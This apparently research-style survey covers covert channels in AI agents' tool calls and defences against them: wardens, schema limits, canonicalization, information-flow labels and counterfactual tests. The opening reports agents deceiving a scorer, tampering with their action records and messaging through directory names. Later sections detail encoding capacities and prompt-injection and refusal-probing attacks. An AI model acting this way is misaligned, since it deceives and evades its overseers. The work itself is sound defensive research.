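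The desire to pass does not fully explain the agents' behavior, because some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. OpenAI's explanation, that the agents had carried over habits from team training, would fit these experiments better. Testing that explanation was outside the investigators' remit.

The agents tried to deceive, and at least 20% of those in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. None tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

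These findings have a serious limitation. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and agents running on that model had taken part in the incident. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them, but they could not rule out that it had.

The behaviour resembles scheming in that the agents knowingly went beyond their task and tried to mislead a check on their work. But the aim they concealed was mostly to pass the test, and there is little sign that they were hiding a lasting aim from people.

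### Prose and tool arguments

The OpenAI incident is a documented case of agents choosing by themselves to communicate through tool arguments, in this case the names they supplied when creating directories. The channel was covert in the sense that it breached policy, since the store was not meant for messages and the agents were not supposed to communicate. One agent, in its reasoning, called it "a covert mailbox among agents". It was not steganography, because anyone who listed the directories could read most of the messages.

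| Work | Where the message was | Who chose the code | Reason to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger and Greenblatt | Prose | Researchers | Training on demonstrations |
| Tailor and colleagues | Prose | Researchers set the rule, and models sometimes chose its form | Instructions |
| Dineen and colleagues | Prose | Agents | A shared score |
| Rippin and colleagues | Prose | Agents | Instructions |
| Wijk and colleagues | Directory names | Agents, using readable text | Mostly passing a test |

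None of these works documents a model deciding for itself to hide a message in an ordinary-looking tool-call argument, such as a ticket's priority or due date. The AgentMark watermark hid bits in agents' choices of tool, but separate software did the encoding.

It is unclear how far the results from prose apply to tool calls and structured outputs. A paragraph can hold a longer message than a priority field, but the message is harder to encode and decode. GPT-5.4-mini often failed one of Tailor and colleagues' rules because 337 of its 400 replies had fewer sentences than the message needed. Receivers also had trouble extracting symbols from words. With a priority field, the sender only has to pick a value and the receiver only has to read it.

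Most current models can probably encode and decode a yes-or-no secret well enough. It matters more that the sender and receiver interpret the signal the same way, that the sender has a reason to send it, and, if the channel must avoid statistical detection, that the sender keeps the usual mix of values. Experiments with messages hidden in prose provide little evidence about these conditions if they measure only encoding and decoding.

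### How likely hidden channels are

A sceptic can fairly say that no experiment or incident described here met all four conditions for a hidden message without some help. In the experiments, researchers supplied the code, the instructions or a score that rewarded leaking. The agents in the OpenAI incident needed no such help, but they did not disguise their messages, even though many of them expected an automated scorer to read the records of their actions. They had an easier method than hiding messages, as did the attackers who put stolen data straight into web addresses.

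The sceptic could add that if the four conditions were independent and each had an even chance of holding, all four would hold in only one case in 16.

However, they are unlikely to be independent, which is the best reason for concern. A more capable model should be better at encoding, decoding and guessing what a copy of itself would do. In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo needed 2,000 demonstrations to use one simple code. Three years later, Gemini 3.5 Flash followed written rules, found its own way to apply them and recovered 89% of its messages. The two tests are too different to measure a rate of progress, but the later one required much less help from researchers.

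The OpenAI incident also weakens the assumption that a model would have no reason to communicate secretly without a long-term plan. An impossible task and a badly understood scoring system, both of which a company could create by accident, were enough to make hundreds of agents break the rules together.

Current evidence suggests that defenders should expect agents under pressure to use unapproved channels, and should look first for readable messages in places such as file names, paths and notes. It is plausible that a model would choose by itself to send hidden messages, but there is much less evidence for this.

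Evidence of what agents do after a defender closes the easy channels would help settle the matter. OpenAI had already replaced the shared store once, on July 6, which erased an earlier message board. Within about a day of the tests restarting, new agents were leaving messages again, and these were also readable. But the new agents had no memory of the first board, so they had not learned from its removal that anyone was reading, and they could still create directories and give them any name.

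## Removing the choices that can carry a message

A defender can destroy a hidden message without recognising it. Software can limit an agent's choices or make some of them itself. For example, if software sorts the keys in every ticket alphabetically before the ticket leaves the company, their order cannot carry a message from the agent.

Network engineers have worked this way for over twenty years. They call a program that looks for hidden messages in traffic or tries to stop them a "warden", a term from the prisoners' problem. A passive warden only watches, while an active warden alters the traffic as it passes. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, a 2002 paper, examines how to run an active warden inside a firewall. It focuses on internet packets because published rules define what each field of a packet means, whereas people can disagree about which details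 of a photograph matter.

The paper's central idea is "minimal requisite fidelity". As Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it, the warden degrades each message enough to destroy anything hidden in the detail while keeping the message acceptable to users. For example, the warden can set unused bits in a packet's header to zero.

A tool call's schema defines every field, much as a protocol defines the fields of a network packet, so software can change many details of a call without affecting what the tool does. It can't do this with a ticket's priority, because the recipient needs the whole value.

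### Narrower schemas

The schema is the first defence, since it applies before the agent writes anything. If the ticket tool accepts only location codes from a list, the agent can't choose between "floor 3" and "third floor". If the tool has no notes field, the agent can't vary the wording of a note. Narrowing a schema removes much of the values layer, including the choice of whether to fill in an optional field.

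Open text fields are common. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) cites a survey of 2,344 tool specifications for customised versions of ChatGPT, in which 36.9% of the specifications had at least one loosely constrained text field, such as a query or a note.

A company can't rewrite the schema of another company's tool, but it can check calls against stricter limits before sending them. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes software that works out such limits from the schema. It rejects optional text longer than 50 characters, and text longer than 100 characters in any field with a name like "note", "comment" or "description". It also rejects any text argument over 10,000 characters and limits an agent to 100 uses of each tool per session.

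These caps prevent an agent from pasting a whole document into a comment, but short secrets still fit. Base64 carries six bits per character, so 50 characters can hold two 128-bit encryption keys, and 100 can hold four. In one of Chinaei's test attacks, an agent tried to read a protected file and inferred from the refusal that the file existed. It then sent an email reading "shadow file exists", which passed every length check.

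The caps can also block honest text. The note in the first ticket example, "Second report this week. Restarting did not help.", is 49 characters long, so one more detail would put it over the stricter limit. Chinaei gives no false-alarm rates.

For each value in a call, ArguShield checks where the value came from, whether the task needs it and whether this recipient should have it, then sends it, removes it or asks the user. Fu and Fu tested four models on 120 simulated tasks. The rate at which private values went out without the necessary permission fell from 84% to 9% on ordinary tasks and from 76% to 6% on high-risk tasks. Task success was 97%, assuming that users approved every request the task needed. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced the rate further, to about 4%, but success on ordinary tasks fell to 75%.

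Another option is to make values coarser. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a weather request that names a cancer hospital and its street address. The software sends only "New York, NY", which is all the weather service needs. It can also round coordinates, delete optional fields and substitute placeholders. Each change reduces the number of different values the agent can send.

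In a test on 307 calls by live models, every rewritten call still contained the fields its tool needed. But when Li and Xu ran 20 tasks to completion against simulated services, four failed. All four were map requests from which the software had removed the addresses the user wanted to find. The software also altered 10% of harmless inputs and missed private data split across several fields.

Both systems are designed for agents that share too much by accident. Neither would have grounds to reject a high-priority printer ticket, because the help desk needs to know the priority.

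### One form for each call

Canonicalization rewrites every equivalent form of a call into one fixed form, which removes most of the choices in the representation layer that could carry a message. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, RFC 8785, does this for JSON by sorting keys, removing spaces between elements, and giving numbers and strings a single strict format, so `5.0` becomes `5`. It is an informational document, not an official internet standard.

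The scheme is mainly used in cryptography, where two programs may format the same data differently but need to compute the same digital signature for it. Each can convert its own copy to the standard form before computing the signature, while the data is sent in its original form. Using the scheme this way would not close the channel, because the receiver would still get the original spacing and key order. To close it, the software has to send the standard version and discard the original, including any copy in the logs.

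RFC 8785 also leaves the characters inside strings unchanged and keeps lists in their original order. Metere's canonicalizer goes further by removing invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters with ordinary ones, and standardizing characters that Unicode can represent in more than one way, such as an "é" stored either as one character or as an "e" plus an accent.

Metere treats these changes as lossless, arguing that the hidden characters have no legitimate use in an agent's text. This is mostly true of English, but Persian spelling uses one of the invisible characters that the canonicalizer strips in Metere's example. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones could also corrupt a Russian customer's name.

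A defender can standardize the names of actions too. In an example from Tailor, an agent can describe the same step as "report" or "notify" and put its fields in either of two orders. The checking software accepts only one name and one order. This is safe if both names trigger exactly the same action. If "notify" also emails a manager, the choice between them is semantic, and software that swaps one for the other changes what the agent does.

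### Fixed rules for equivalent actions

Suppose a repair can be due on any of the next four working days and the company doesn't mind which. A rule that always picks the earliest day removes the agent's choice, which could otherwise carry two bits of a hidden message. Tailor calls such a rule a tie-break.

A simple rule can have side effects, such as scheduling too many repairs for the same day. Tailor's protocol can instead use random numbers from a public source that the agent doesn't control. Anyone can repeat the draw and check that the agent followed it. The protocol fixes in advance which number applies to which message, so that an agent can't keep drawing until it gets the day it wants.

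Tie-breaking can remove a semantic choice, which narrower schemas and canonicalization usually leave in place. But the software that breaks the tie needs a list of the acceptable options. It can get free days from a calendar, for example, but for many decisions only the agent can identify the options. If the agent writes the list, it can still send a signal by leaving an option out.

The options also have to be equivalent. An agent might have chosen Friday because a spare part arrives on Thursday, in which case the rule would send a technician too early. Medium and high priority are not equivalent, because they mean different things to the help desk.

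### Rewriting free text

If a field has to hold prose, software can reword the text. Metere's monitor does this with fixed rules that replace each group of synonyms with one word and standardize contractions and passive sentences. It can also ask a language model to rephrase the whole message, which removes patterns that a list of rules would miss.

Anwar and colleagues instructed a model to rewrite text with its own vocabulary, sentence breaks and punctuation while preserving every fact and degree of certainty. A rewrite of "roughly 37%", for example, has to give the same figure with the same uncertainty. Rewriting should remove messages hidden in the wording, but messages hidden in the meaning will survive. If an agent could reasonably report either 37% or 38%, it can use that choice to send a message, because the rewriter will keep whichever figure the agent chose.

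Some text has to stay unchanged. A printer's serial number and a piece of encoded data may both look like random characters, but changing a real serial number would make it useless. The defender needs to check it against an inventory instead.

The evidence for rewriting as a defence is mixed. Dineen and colleagues found that rewording messages between agents with an established private code lowered the receiver's success rate from 98.8% to 45%. When they reworded messages from the start, agents learned to communicate anyway. Some of the rewrites also changed facts, for example by describing available logs as under active review.

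Using a model to rewrite messages also adds cost and delay, and an attacker's text might contain instructions aimed at that model. In Metere's design, text goes out unrewritten if the rewriting model is unavailable.

Tailor's protocol avoids these problems by having the agent fill in a small set of fields, which a fixed program turns into a message. This prevents the agent from controlling the wording, but also limits it to saying what the fields allow.

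### Limits on rate and timing

The last group of defences acts when the call is ready to be sent. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents that sends requests in batches at fixed times, pads structured outputs to a fixed size, and limits how much an agent can send. These measures are meant to make covert channels slow enough to be hard to exploit and possible to monitor, without any guarantee of eliminating them.

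The timing channel is difficult to close completely. Metere's monitor can add a random delay to each message, which makes the pauses harder to read. Rounding the pauses to fixed steps left about a fifth of the channel open. Releasing messages at a constant pace closed it completely in the test, where the sender was fast enough to have a message ready for each release.

A slower sender could leave some releases empty. If the software can release one ticket every ten minutes, the presence or absence of a ticket can carry up to one bit each time, or up to 144 bits a day. To hide the gaps, the software must send filler messages. Metere's monitor can do this but does not by default, because filler is intrusive. Outsiders cannot tell filler from real traffic on an encrypted network link, but a filler ticket could send a technician to check a printer that is working.

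A rate limit slows the remaining channels but doesn't close them. It can also delay legitimate work. A limit of ten tickets a day might be more than enough in a normal week but far too low on the day the network fails.

### One ticket through the sequence

Suppose the agent writes this ticket, with notes in its own words:

```json
{
  "priority": "high",
  "title": "Printer offline",
  "notes": "Second report this week. Restarting did not help.",
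  "location": "3rd floor",
  "category": "hardware",
  "due_date": "2026-12-11"
}
```

Apart from the notes, the agent has the same choices as in the earlier audit. The table gives the most that someone with the raw text of the call could learn, ignoring timing and the spaces between elements.

| Defence | Change to the ticket | Bits outside the notes | Bits in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 14.5 | No fixed limit |
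| Narrower schema | Location comes from a list; notes have a 100-character limit | 12.5 | 600, as Base64 |
| Canonicalization | Keys go in alphabetical order | 3 | 600, as Base64 |
| Tie-break | Due date is the earliest available day | 1 | 600, as Base64 |
| Rewriting | Software rewords the notes and rejects encoded text | 1 | 2 |
| Rate limit | The agent can open ten tickets a day | 1 | 2 |

The two bits left in the notes come from the choice of facts. The agent can mention or omit the earlier report, and mention or omit the failed restart. The finished call might look like this:

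```json
{"category":"hardware","due_date":"2026-12-08","location":"F3","notes":"Repeat fault this week. A restart did not fix it.","priority":"high","title":"Printer offline"}
```

Each ticket can now carry three bits, so ten tickets a day can carry 30 bits. Leaking a 128-bit key would take at least five days, but a yes-or-no answer would still fit in the first ticket.

### Metere's monitor and its tests

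For text, Metere's monitor combines most of these defences in ten stages. It standardizes the message first, then checks for credentials, encoded data and near-copies of earlier messages. The rewriting stages come next, followed by controls on timing and volume. The monitor checks for encoded data before rewriting so that it can estimate how much the sender was trying to hide.

That estimate counts against a bit budget for each destination, which refills at a fixed rate. Each suspicious message uses some of the budget, and longer blocks of encoded data use more. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages. The estimate is deliberately high, so a legitimate attachment can use up the budget. But a ticket marked "high" contains nothing that looks encoded, so the scanner would probably not count it.

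To test the monitor, Metere wrote fifteen encoders, which are programs that hide data in text, timing, images or sound. Each had a matching decoder that tried to recover the data after the monitor had acted. With every stage of the monitor active, residual capacity was zero for fourteen of the encoders. The monitor could only limit the capacity of the other one, which hid data in the average brightness of images.

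With the default settings, most stages only log what they find, so synonyms and encoded blocks still carried data in the results described earlier. Data hidden in spaces and punctuation also got through, although the monitor flagged all of it. The result for spaces is odd because one of the paper's diagrams shows the canonicalizer removing them, and that stage was active.

The zeros apply only to the encoders that Metere tested. None of the text encoders hid data in a choice between different actions, and a synonym missing from the monitor's rules could survive. Metere gives no separate result for message size and does not test the rewriting model. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) warns that some network covert channels adjust automatically to get past new filters. It proposes a warden that also changes its behaviour over time.

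Metere's measure also counts a blocked message as a success, because the decoder receives nothing. A monitor that blocked every message would therefore get the same zeros. The paper doesn't measure how many honest messages get through with every stage active, which a company would need to know before turning them all on.

Metere works for Enclawed, the company whose product includes the monitor, and designed both the defence and the attacks on it. Other people can add encoders to the benchmark, and independent ones would be a stronger test. The text stages check only the text of outgoing messages. Metere says structured interactive elements need a separate checkpoint, so a company could not assume that the monitor covers every field of every tool call.

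### Tailor's verifier

Tailor's protocol places a small program, the verifier, between agents that might be colluding. The verifier lets a message into their shared record only if the message follows the current policy, uses the right public random number and comes directly after the last accepted message. The content must also fit the permitted fields and be in standard form.

Finally, the message must carry proof that it follows these rules, which can be a cryptographic proof or a statement from secure hardware. After any later change, even a human reviewer's correction, the message must go through the verifier again.

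For messages that pass, Tailor proves an upper limit on the total leak:

I(S; T | A, R) ≤ Σ I(S; Zₜ | Cₜ) + Σ ρₜ

Here S is the secret, T is the series of accepted messages, A is the information the agents may use, and R is the public random numbers. Zₜ is the permitted content of message *t*, and Cₜ is A, R and the earlier messages. The last term, ρₜ, is a declared allowance for other channels, such as timing and effects on the agents' surroundings. In words, the messages leak no more than their permitted content reveals plus the sum of these allowances.

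The proof first divides the total leak into the amount each message adds to the ones before it. Each message depends only on A, R, its permitted content and whatever the verifier failed to control, so it can't reveal more than the content and the uncontrolled part together. Tailor then assumes that the uncontrolled part reveals no more than the declared allowance, and adds up the limits for all the messages. For the hundred three-bit tickets mentioned earlier, an allowance of 0.1 bits per ticket would raise the total limit from 300 bits to 310.

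The result depends heavily on that assumption. If a defender allows 0.1 bits for timing when an agent can actually send two bits through its pauses, the formula will still produce a limit, but the limit will be wrong. The limit also covers only messages that go through the verifier, so agents must have no other way to communicate.

In the strict setting, the best decoder did no better than blind guessing (a decoder advantage of 0.0000). The estimated leak was at most 0.0636 bits. These figures are compatible because a weak statistical connection may not improve a decoder's guesses, and small samples can produce a positive estimate even when nothing leaks. If the agents did leak 0.0636 bits per message, leaking a 128-bit key would take about 2,000 messages.

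The strict setting was synthetic and lacked the variability of live models. Planning and negotiation leaked most in the broader tests with open models. The lowest usefulness score in those tests was 0.43, compared with 0.89 in the strict setting.

Tailor also tested an automated attacker that searched for better ways to signal. The attacker's best decoder advantage was only 0.05, but the same results list a worst-case leakage estimate of 2.585 bits, which is log₂ 6, the capacity of a free choice among six options. The paper does not reconcile the two figures, so the small decoder advantage offers limited reassurance.

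The full protocol, which produces a proof for every message, took a median of 27.53 seconds per turn, so a session of ten calls would take more than four and a half minutes. Tailor also tested a version that produces a proof about once every six turns. The other turns took a median of 0.327 milliseconds but had no proof.

In the comparison described earlier, a simple schema check also reduced decoder advantage to zero, so the experiments do not show that the proofs are worth this overhead. The proofs may still be useful to an outside auditor who doesn't trust the company running the agents. A company that only wants to restrict its own agents could start with the schema check and add proofs if it needs them.

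### Why these methods stall at semantic choice

The three bits left in the finished ticket record whether the fault is urgent, whether it has happened before and whether someone has tried a restart. An active warden removes detail the recipient doesn't need, but the help desk needs all three answers.

Software could close the priority channel by marking every printer fault as medium, but urgent faults would then wait with the rest. It could also delete the notes, but a technician might then waste time restarting a printer that had already been restarted. Each further bit the defender removes makes the ticket less useful.

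Tailor's bound leads to the same difficulty. Its content term would be zero if each message's content depended only on permitted information and public random numbers, because the secret could not then affect the content. To guarantee this for a ticket's priority, the defender would need a program that computes the priority from permitted information alone, and a company with such a program would not need the agent's judgement.

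Semantic choices can also be easy for a receiver to read. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared six kinds of signal in agents' web requests and found that the choice between options worked best, with 93.8% recovery accuracy.

For each field, a defender therefore has to decide whether the agent's judgement is worth the information the agent could leak. A fixed rule may be good enough for due dates, and a list is usually better than free text for locations. Priority is harder, because a poor rule could leave an urgent fault unrepaired. But the agent can reveal the company's sale through its choice of priority only if it knows about the sale. An agent that has never had access to the emails could choose either priority without revealing anything about them.

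## Keeping secrets away from outgoing calls

The simplest way to stop an agent from leaking a secret is to never give it the secret, but many jobs involve both confidential data and outsiders. For these jobs, a defender can use information-flow control, which tracks what data influenced an output and blocks the flows the policy forbids. One part of the system can then read the secret while another part writes outgoing calls without access to it.

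### Labels and the check before a call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design in which software attaches a two-part label to a piece of data. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data. The integrity part records whether the data came from a trusted source, such as the user, or an untrusted one, such as a web page.

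When data mix, the result takes the stricter label. If sales and finance may read one document, and finance and legal may read another, only finance may read a summary of both. In symbols, where R is the set of permitted readers:

R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The summary also counts as trusted only if both documents are trusted. Researchers use the term "taint tracking" for carrying labels from inputs to outputs in this way.

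Before a call is sent, ordinary code compares its labels with the policy. Under the confidentiality rule, everyone who will receive an argument must be among its permitted readers. Under the integrity rule, the agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. Even if a prompt injection manipulates the model, it can't change the result of this comparison.

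### A customer record and a meeting

Suppose Alice, an account manager, asks an agent to read a customer's record and book a meeting with Omar, a consultant at another firm. The record includes a note that the customer is about to cancel. Only Alice and her colleague Ben may read the note.

1. Alice's request enters the model's context, which is all the text the model can see. The request is trusted, and anyone may read it.
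2. The agent fetches the record. Software labels it as trusted and readable by Alice and Ben.
3. The record enters the context, so the whole context is now readable only by Alice and Ben.
4. The model writes a call that invites Omar to a meeting on Tuesday at ten. Every argument takes the label of the context.
5. The software finds that Omar would receive the invitation but is not a permitted reader, so it blocks the call.

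"Tuesday at ten" contains nothing from the record, but the software blocks it because the model had read the record when it chose the time, and the choice could be a signal. The software therefore also blocks bookings that carry no hidden information.

FIDES can avoid this if, at step 3, the software stores the record in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The context keeps its original label, so the model can invite Omar using Alice's request alone. If the model puts the variable in the invitation's notes, the software checks the stored record's label and blocks the call.

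### Explicit and implicit flows

The record can influence the invitation in two ways:

```python
# Explicit flow: the invitation contains the note
book_meeting("Omar", day="Tuesday", notes=record.note)

# Implicit flow: the note decides the day
if record.cancelling:
    book_meeting("Omar", day="Monday")
else:
    book_meeting("Omar", day="Friday")
```

An explicit flow copies the secret, or something computed from it, into an argument. In an implicit flow, the secret determines which call the agent makes. The last two invitations contain no text from the record, but if Omar knows the rule, he can work out from the day whether the customer is cancelling.

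Software can track each value through an ordinary program line by line and mark everything inside the "if" as dependent on the record. Nobody can yet do this reliably inside a language model, where any word in the context may have influenced any word of the output. Costa and colleagues therefore give the model's output the combined labels of everything in its context.

Rewording the text doesn't remove this coarse label. The design in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps a list of every record the agent has read and checks that list against the destination, so it can catch paraphrases and coded references that a scan of the outgoing text would miss. But reading one confidential record restricts everything the agent writes afterwards, even if it is unrelated to that record.

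*GIF* (2026) tries to make the labels finer by measuring how sensitive a model's output is to each part of its input, so that a private note with no measurable influence would not restrict the output. The guarantee rests on an approximation of the model's behaviour around one input. This is a weakness against covert channels, because the defender needs to know what the agent would have written if the secret had been quite different.

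*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by never showing confidential text to the agent. The agent writes code that processes the text inside a sealed wrapper, and a compiler rejects any code that could print the contents or send them over the network.

### How CaMeL and FIDES divide the work

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system with two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The quarantined model reads documents and extracts values, but cannot use tools. Separate software runs the program, tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags at every tool call.

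For Alice's request, the privileged model, which never sees the record, would write a program that fetches it and books the meeting. The program is written before the agent reads anything, so text planted in the record can't add a call to it. The text can still influence which of the program's branches runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering".

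FIDES lets the planning model choose each step after receiving the result of the last one. It also has a quarantined model, and software can restrict that model's answers to a fixed form such as yes or no. If Alice wants an urgent meeting only when the customer is about to cancel, the planning model can send the quarantined model that question and receive only the answer. A policy may allow this because the answer carries at most one bit. The choice of meeting day can then reveal that bit to Omar, and the bits add up over many bookings.

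Costa and colleagues claim only "explicit secrecy" for FIDES, meaning that it stops explicit flows. Its confidentiality rule covers a call's arguments, so someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something. The guarantee also excludes timing and the length of network packets. The researchers considered noninterference too restrictive because an agent that had read anything confidential could make almost no calls with publicly visible effects.

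CaMeL blocks the simplest implicit flows, such as a call inside an "if" that depends on a secret. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a gap in this protection. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If a secret causes the program to skip a change, the old value reveals the secret but still has a public label. Security researchers have known about this problem in other systems since the 1970s.

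Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They proved that every program written in it satisfies a form of noninterference, and verified the proof with a proof checker. Like most such guarantees, this one does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes.

### Extensions in 2026

CaMeL checks each call as it happens. *CaMeLoT* also checks the whole program before any tool runs, which suits rules about the order of steps. For example, a company could require Alice's approval before any invitation to an outsider. If a path through the program would break the rule, the software returns that path to the privileged model, which can repair the program. The check assumes that loops may stop after any number of rounds, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

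Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all running CaMeL, in which a coordinator collected job applicants' details from a database agent and passed them to a notification agent. An instruction planted in the database reached the notification agent inside the coordinator's message. The notification agent treated the message as a trusted request and emailed the details to the attacker. The researchers' version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels on the data.

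*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), another Microsoft design, applies labels to the command line, where a single command can open hundreds of files. It tracks which files and websites a command actually opens, combines their labels, and checks the result before any data leaves. It stores labels with the files, so a secret that the agent saves in one session keeps its label in later sessions. It also treats a request to fetch a web page as an outgoing message, because the address can carry data.

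*SPA* (2026) extends labels to agents that carry information from one request to the next. When a tool has not been labelled yet, *APPA* (2026) records its output as unresolved, so that the missing label never makes a check more lenient.

### The cost in completed tasks

These designs work very well against prompt injection. On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and none on FIDES with its policies enabled, after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged. FLOWSH blocked all 40 attacks in its test, even though the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the planted text reached the model.

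With this protection, the agents complete far fewer tasks. The table shows how many they completed when nobody was attacking them and no human could approve a blocked action.

| System and test | Completed without policy checks | Completed with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 84% (ordinary agent) | 50% |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo banking tasks, MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 38% |
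| FLOWSH, office tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol | 94% (ordinary agent) | 59% |
| FLOWSH, Terminal-Bench, GPT-6.2 Sol | 78% (ordinary agent) | 62% |

The FIDES figures are unweighted averages over four types of task. An ordinary agent under the same policies completed 42%, so hiding data in variables recovered about eight percentage points. The CaMeL figures come from reruns by Garby and colleagues, with only 48 runs per cell. They understate how much CaMeL reduces task completion because the first column already includes its division into two models. On another benchmark, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this division without any data policies lowered completion by 21.6 points on average across five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

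With GPT-5.2 and the agent's checks on, Garby and colleagues' agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate. The comparison is somewhat tilted in the agent's favor because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets its model declare in advance that it will treat certain untrusted data as trusted. Two attacks out of 1,296 succeeded, both by replacing a file of payment instructions that the user had told the agent to follow.

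Most of FLOWSH's losses came from tasks that needed both untrusted and confidential data. It completed only 6 of the 27 runs of this kind, but all 24 runs in which the data were either entirely trusted or entirely public. When a simulated person could approve blocked actions, it completed 21 of the 27. The simulated person never made a mistake, whereas most of the human testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

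The low attack rates are only partly due to the labels. In 97 of the banking test's 144 pairs of task and attack, the user's task gave the agent no reason to make the call the attack needed, so planning before reading was usually enough to defeat the attack. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test.

None of these tests measured whether a model could leak a secret on its own initiative. FIDES's tests used variables only to hide untrusted data, never to hide confidential data as in Alice's example.

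### When a refusal reveals something

Suppose the software blocks Omar's invitation only if the customer's record mentions a cancellation. The agent never sees the record, but it can see the block, so it learns about the cancellation. Chinaei calls this kind of leak "causality laundering", in which an agent attempts a forbidden action, learns something from the refusal, and passes it on in a later call that looks harmless. Ordinary labeling doesn't catch it because the refused call returned no data to label.

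One refusal may reveal only a single bit, though an explanation such as "salary records are restricted" reveals more. An agent that makes many attempts can gradually work out what the system protects. Garby and colleagues found a similar weakness in CaMeL, which asks the privileged model for a new program when one fails. The software that manages these retries does not track labels, so repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time. Their own agent tests its program on made-up data until it works, so its failed attempts do not depend on real data.

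Chinaei proposes keeping a graph of the session that includes both refused and successful calls. The software links each refused call to the agent's next call and blocks any call it can trace back to a refusal.

Chinaei tested this on three hand-built attacks. One was the email described earlier about a protected file, another passed untrusted text through a formatting tool on its way out, and the third used a contact record with one untrusted field. The graph blocked all three, while a simpler check of the session's history blocked none. Each decision took less than a millisecond. Chinaei designed each attack to need a feature that the simpler check lacked, so the result shows what the graph can represent but gives little idea of how it would perform in use.

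The software links a refusal to the next call only by their order. Chinaei acknowledges that it may therefore block a harmless call and miss a leak several calls later. Worse, the published algorithm, read literally, records the second blocked call as a new refusal, so it would block the third call and every later call in the session. A usable version would need an exception, perhaps for calls that send nothing outside the company.

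The refusal in the file test also revealed less than the agent claimed in its email. The software blocked the file because of its name, so it would have refused the request whether or not the file existed. A defender can get the same effect by basing refusals only on information the agent already has and wording them all the same way. If the software blocks every outside invitation after the agent opens any customer record, the block reveals nothing about a particular customer.

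### Protection against attackers and against the model

FLOWSH's designers tested a policy that allows data to leave if either the recipient may read it or nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. This is reasonable protection against prompt injection, because an attacker's text is untrusted, and once it influences the agent, data can go only to recipients who may read it. But Alice's request and the record are both trusted, so the policy would let the agent send Omar the whole note.

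A defender worried about a scheming model has to enforce the confidentiality rule even when every input is trusted. Kim and colleagues point out that FLOWSH can do this with a small change to its settings, but it would then request more approvals or complete fewer tasks. They did not measure either effect. In their tests, all 15 runs that used trusted but confidential data finished without asking for approval. The stricter rule could interrupt any of them that sent data to someone outside the list of readers.

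Complete separation gives a much stronger guarantee. If S is the secret, X is everything the planning model has seen, and Y is the call it writes, then

I(S; Y | X) = 0

as long as S can affect Y only through X. The call reveals nothing about the secret beyond what X already reveals, however capable the model is and whatever code it shares with a receiver. No test of the output can give that assurance.

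The guarantee doesn't cover the quarantined model, which has read the secret and could encode it in an answer. If Alice's agent asks that model how long the meeting should be, its choice of "30 minutes" or "45 minutes" could be a signal. The answer keeps its confidential label, so it can reach Omar only if the policy makes an exception. The labels must also be correct. *SoK* (2026) notes that CaMeL depends on a trustworthy request and correctly written policies, and that individually permitted flows can still combine into a leak.

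Separation fails when the task requires the secret. If Alice wants Omar's help in keeping the customer, the invitation has to mention the cancellation. Alice can approve that disclosure, but the model that writes the invitation must also know about the cancellation, and may have read other things in the record. Its choice of day or wording could then reveal more to Omar than Alice meant to release.

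She can reduce that risk by giving the model only the fact she wants Omar to know, or by writing the sentence herself. Some tasks don't allow this, such as when a help-desk agent sets priorities according to employees' medical needs and so has to let confidential information affect a field that other staff can see. In these cases, the defender has to rely on limiting the agent's choices and looking for signs that it is misusing them.

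## Detecting a channel by its effects

If an agent leaks a secret through a ticket's priority, the secret must change the priority at least sometimes. A defender who can run the agent in a test system can look for this by changing the secret and comparing the tickets.

### Replaying a task with a different secret

Suppose the IT department suspects that news of the company sale is affecting its agent's printer tickets. It saves everything the agent received during one task, including the fault report, the emails and the replies from each tool. It then copies this record and edits the emails to say the sale has fallen through, changing nothing else. It runs the agent 200 times on each version, in a system where no ticket reaches a real technician.

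The agent marks the fault as high priority in 120 runs (60%) when the sale is on and in 80 runs (40%) when it is off. Some difference would arise by chance. If the sale had no effect, the best estimate of the agent's usual rate would be 50%, and the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it typically varies by chance, would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.05

The observed difference of 20 percentage points is four standard errors. Chance would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about once in 16,000 tests.

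This is a statistical test of probabilistic noninterference, and it can detect a channel even if each of the 400 tickets would pass inspection on its own.

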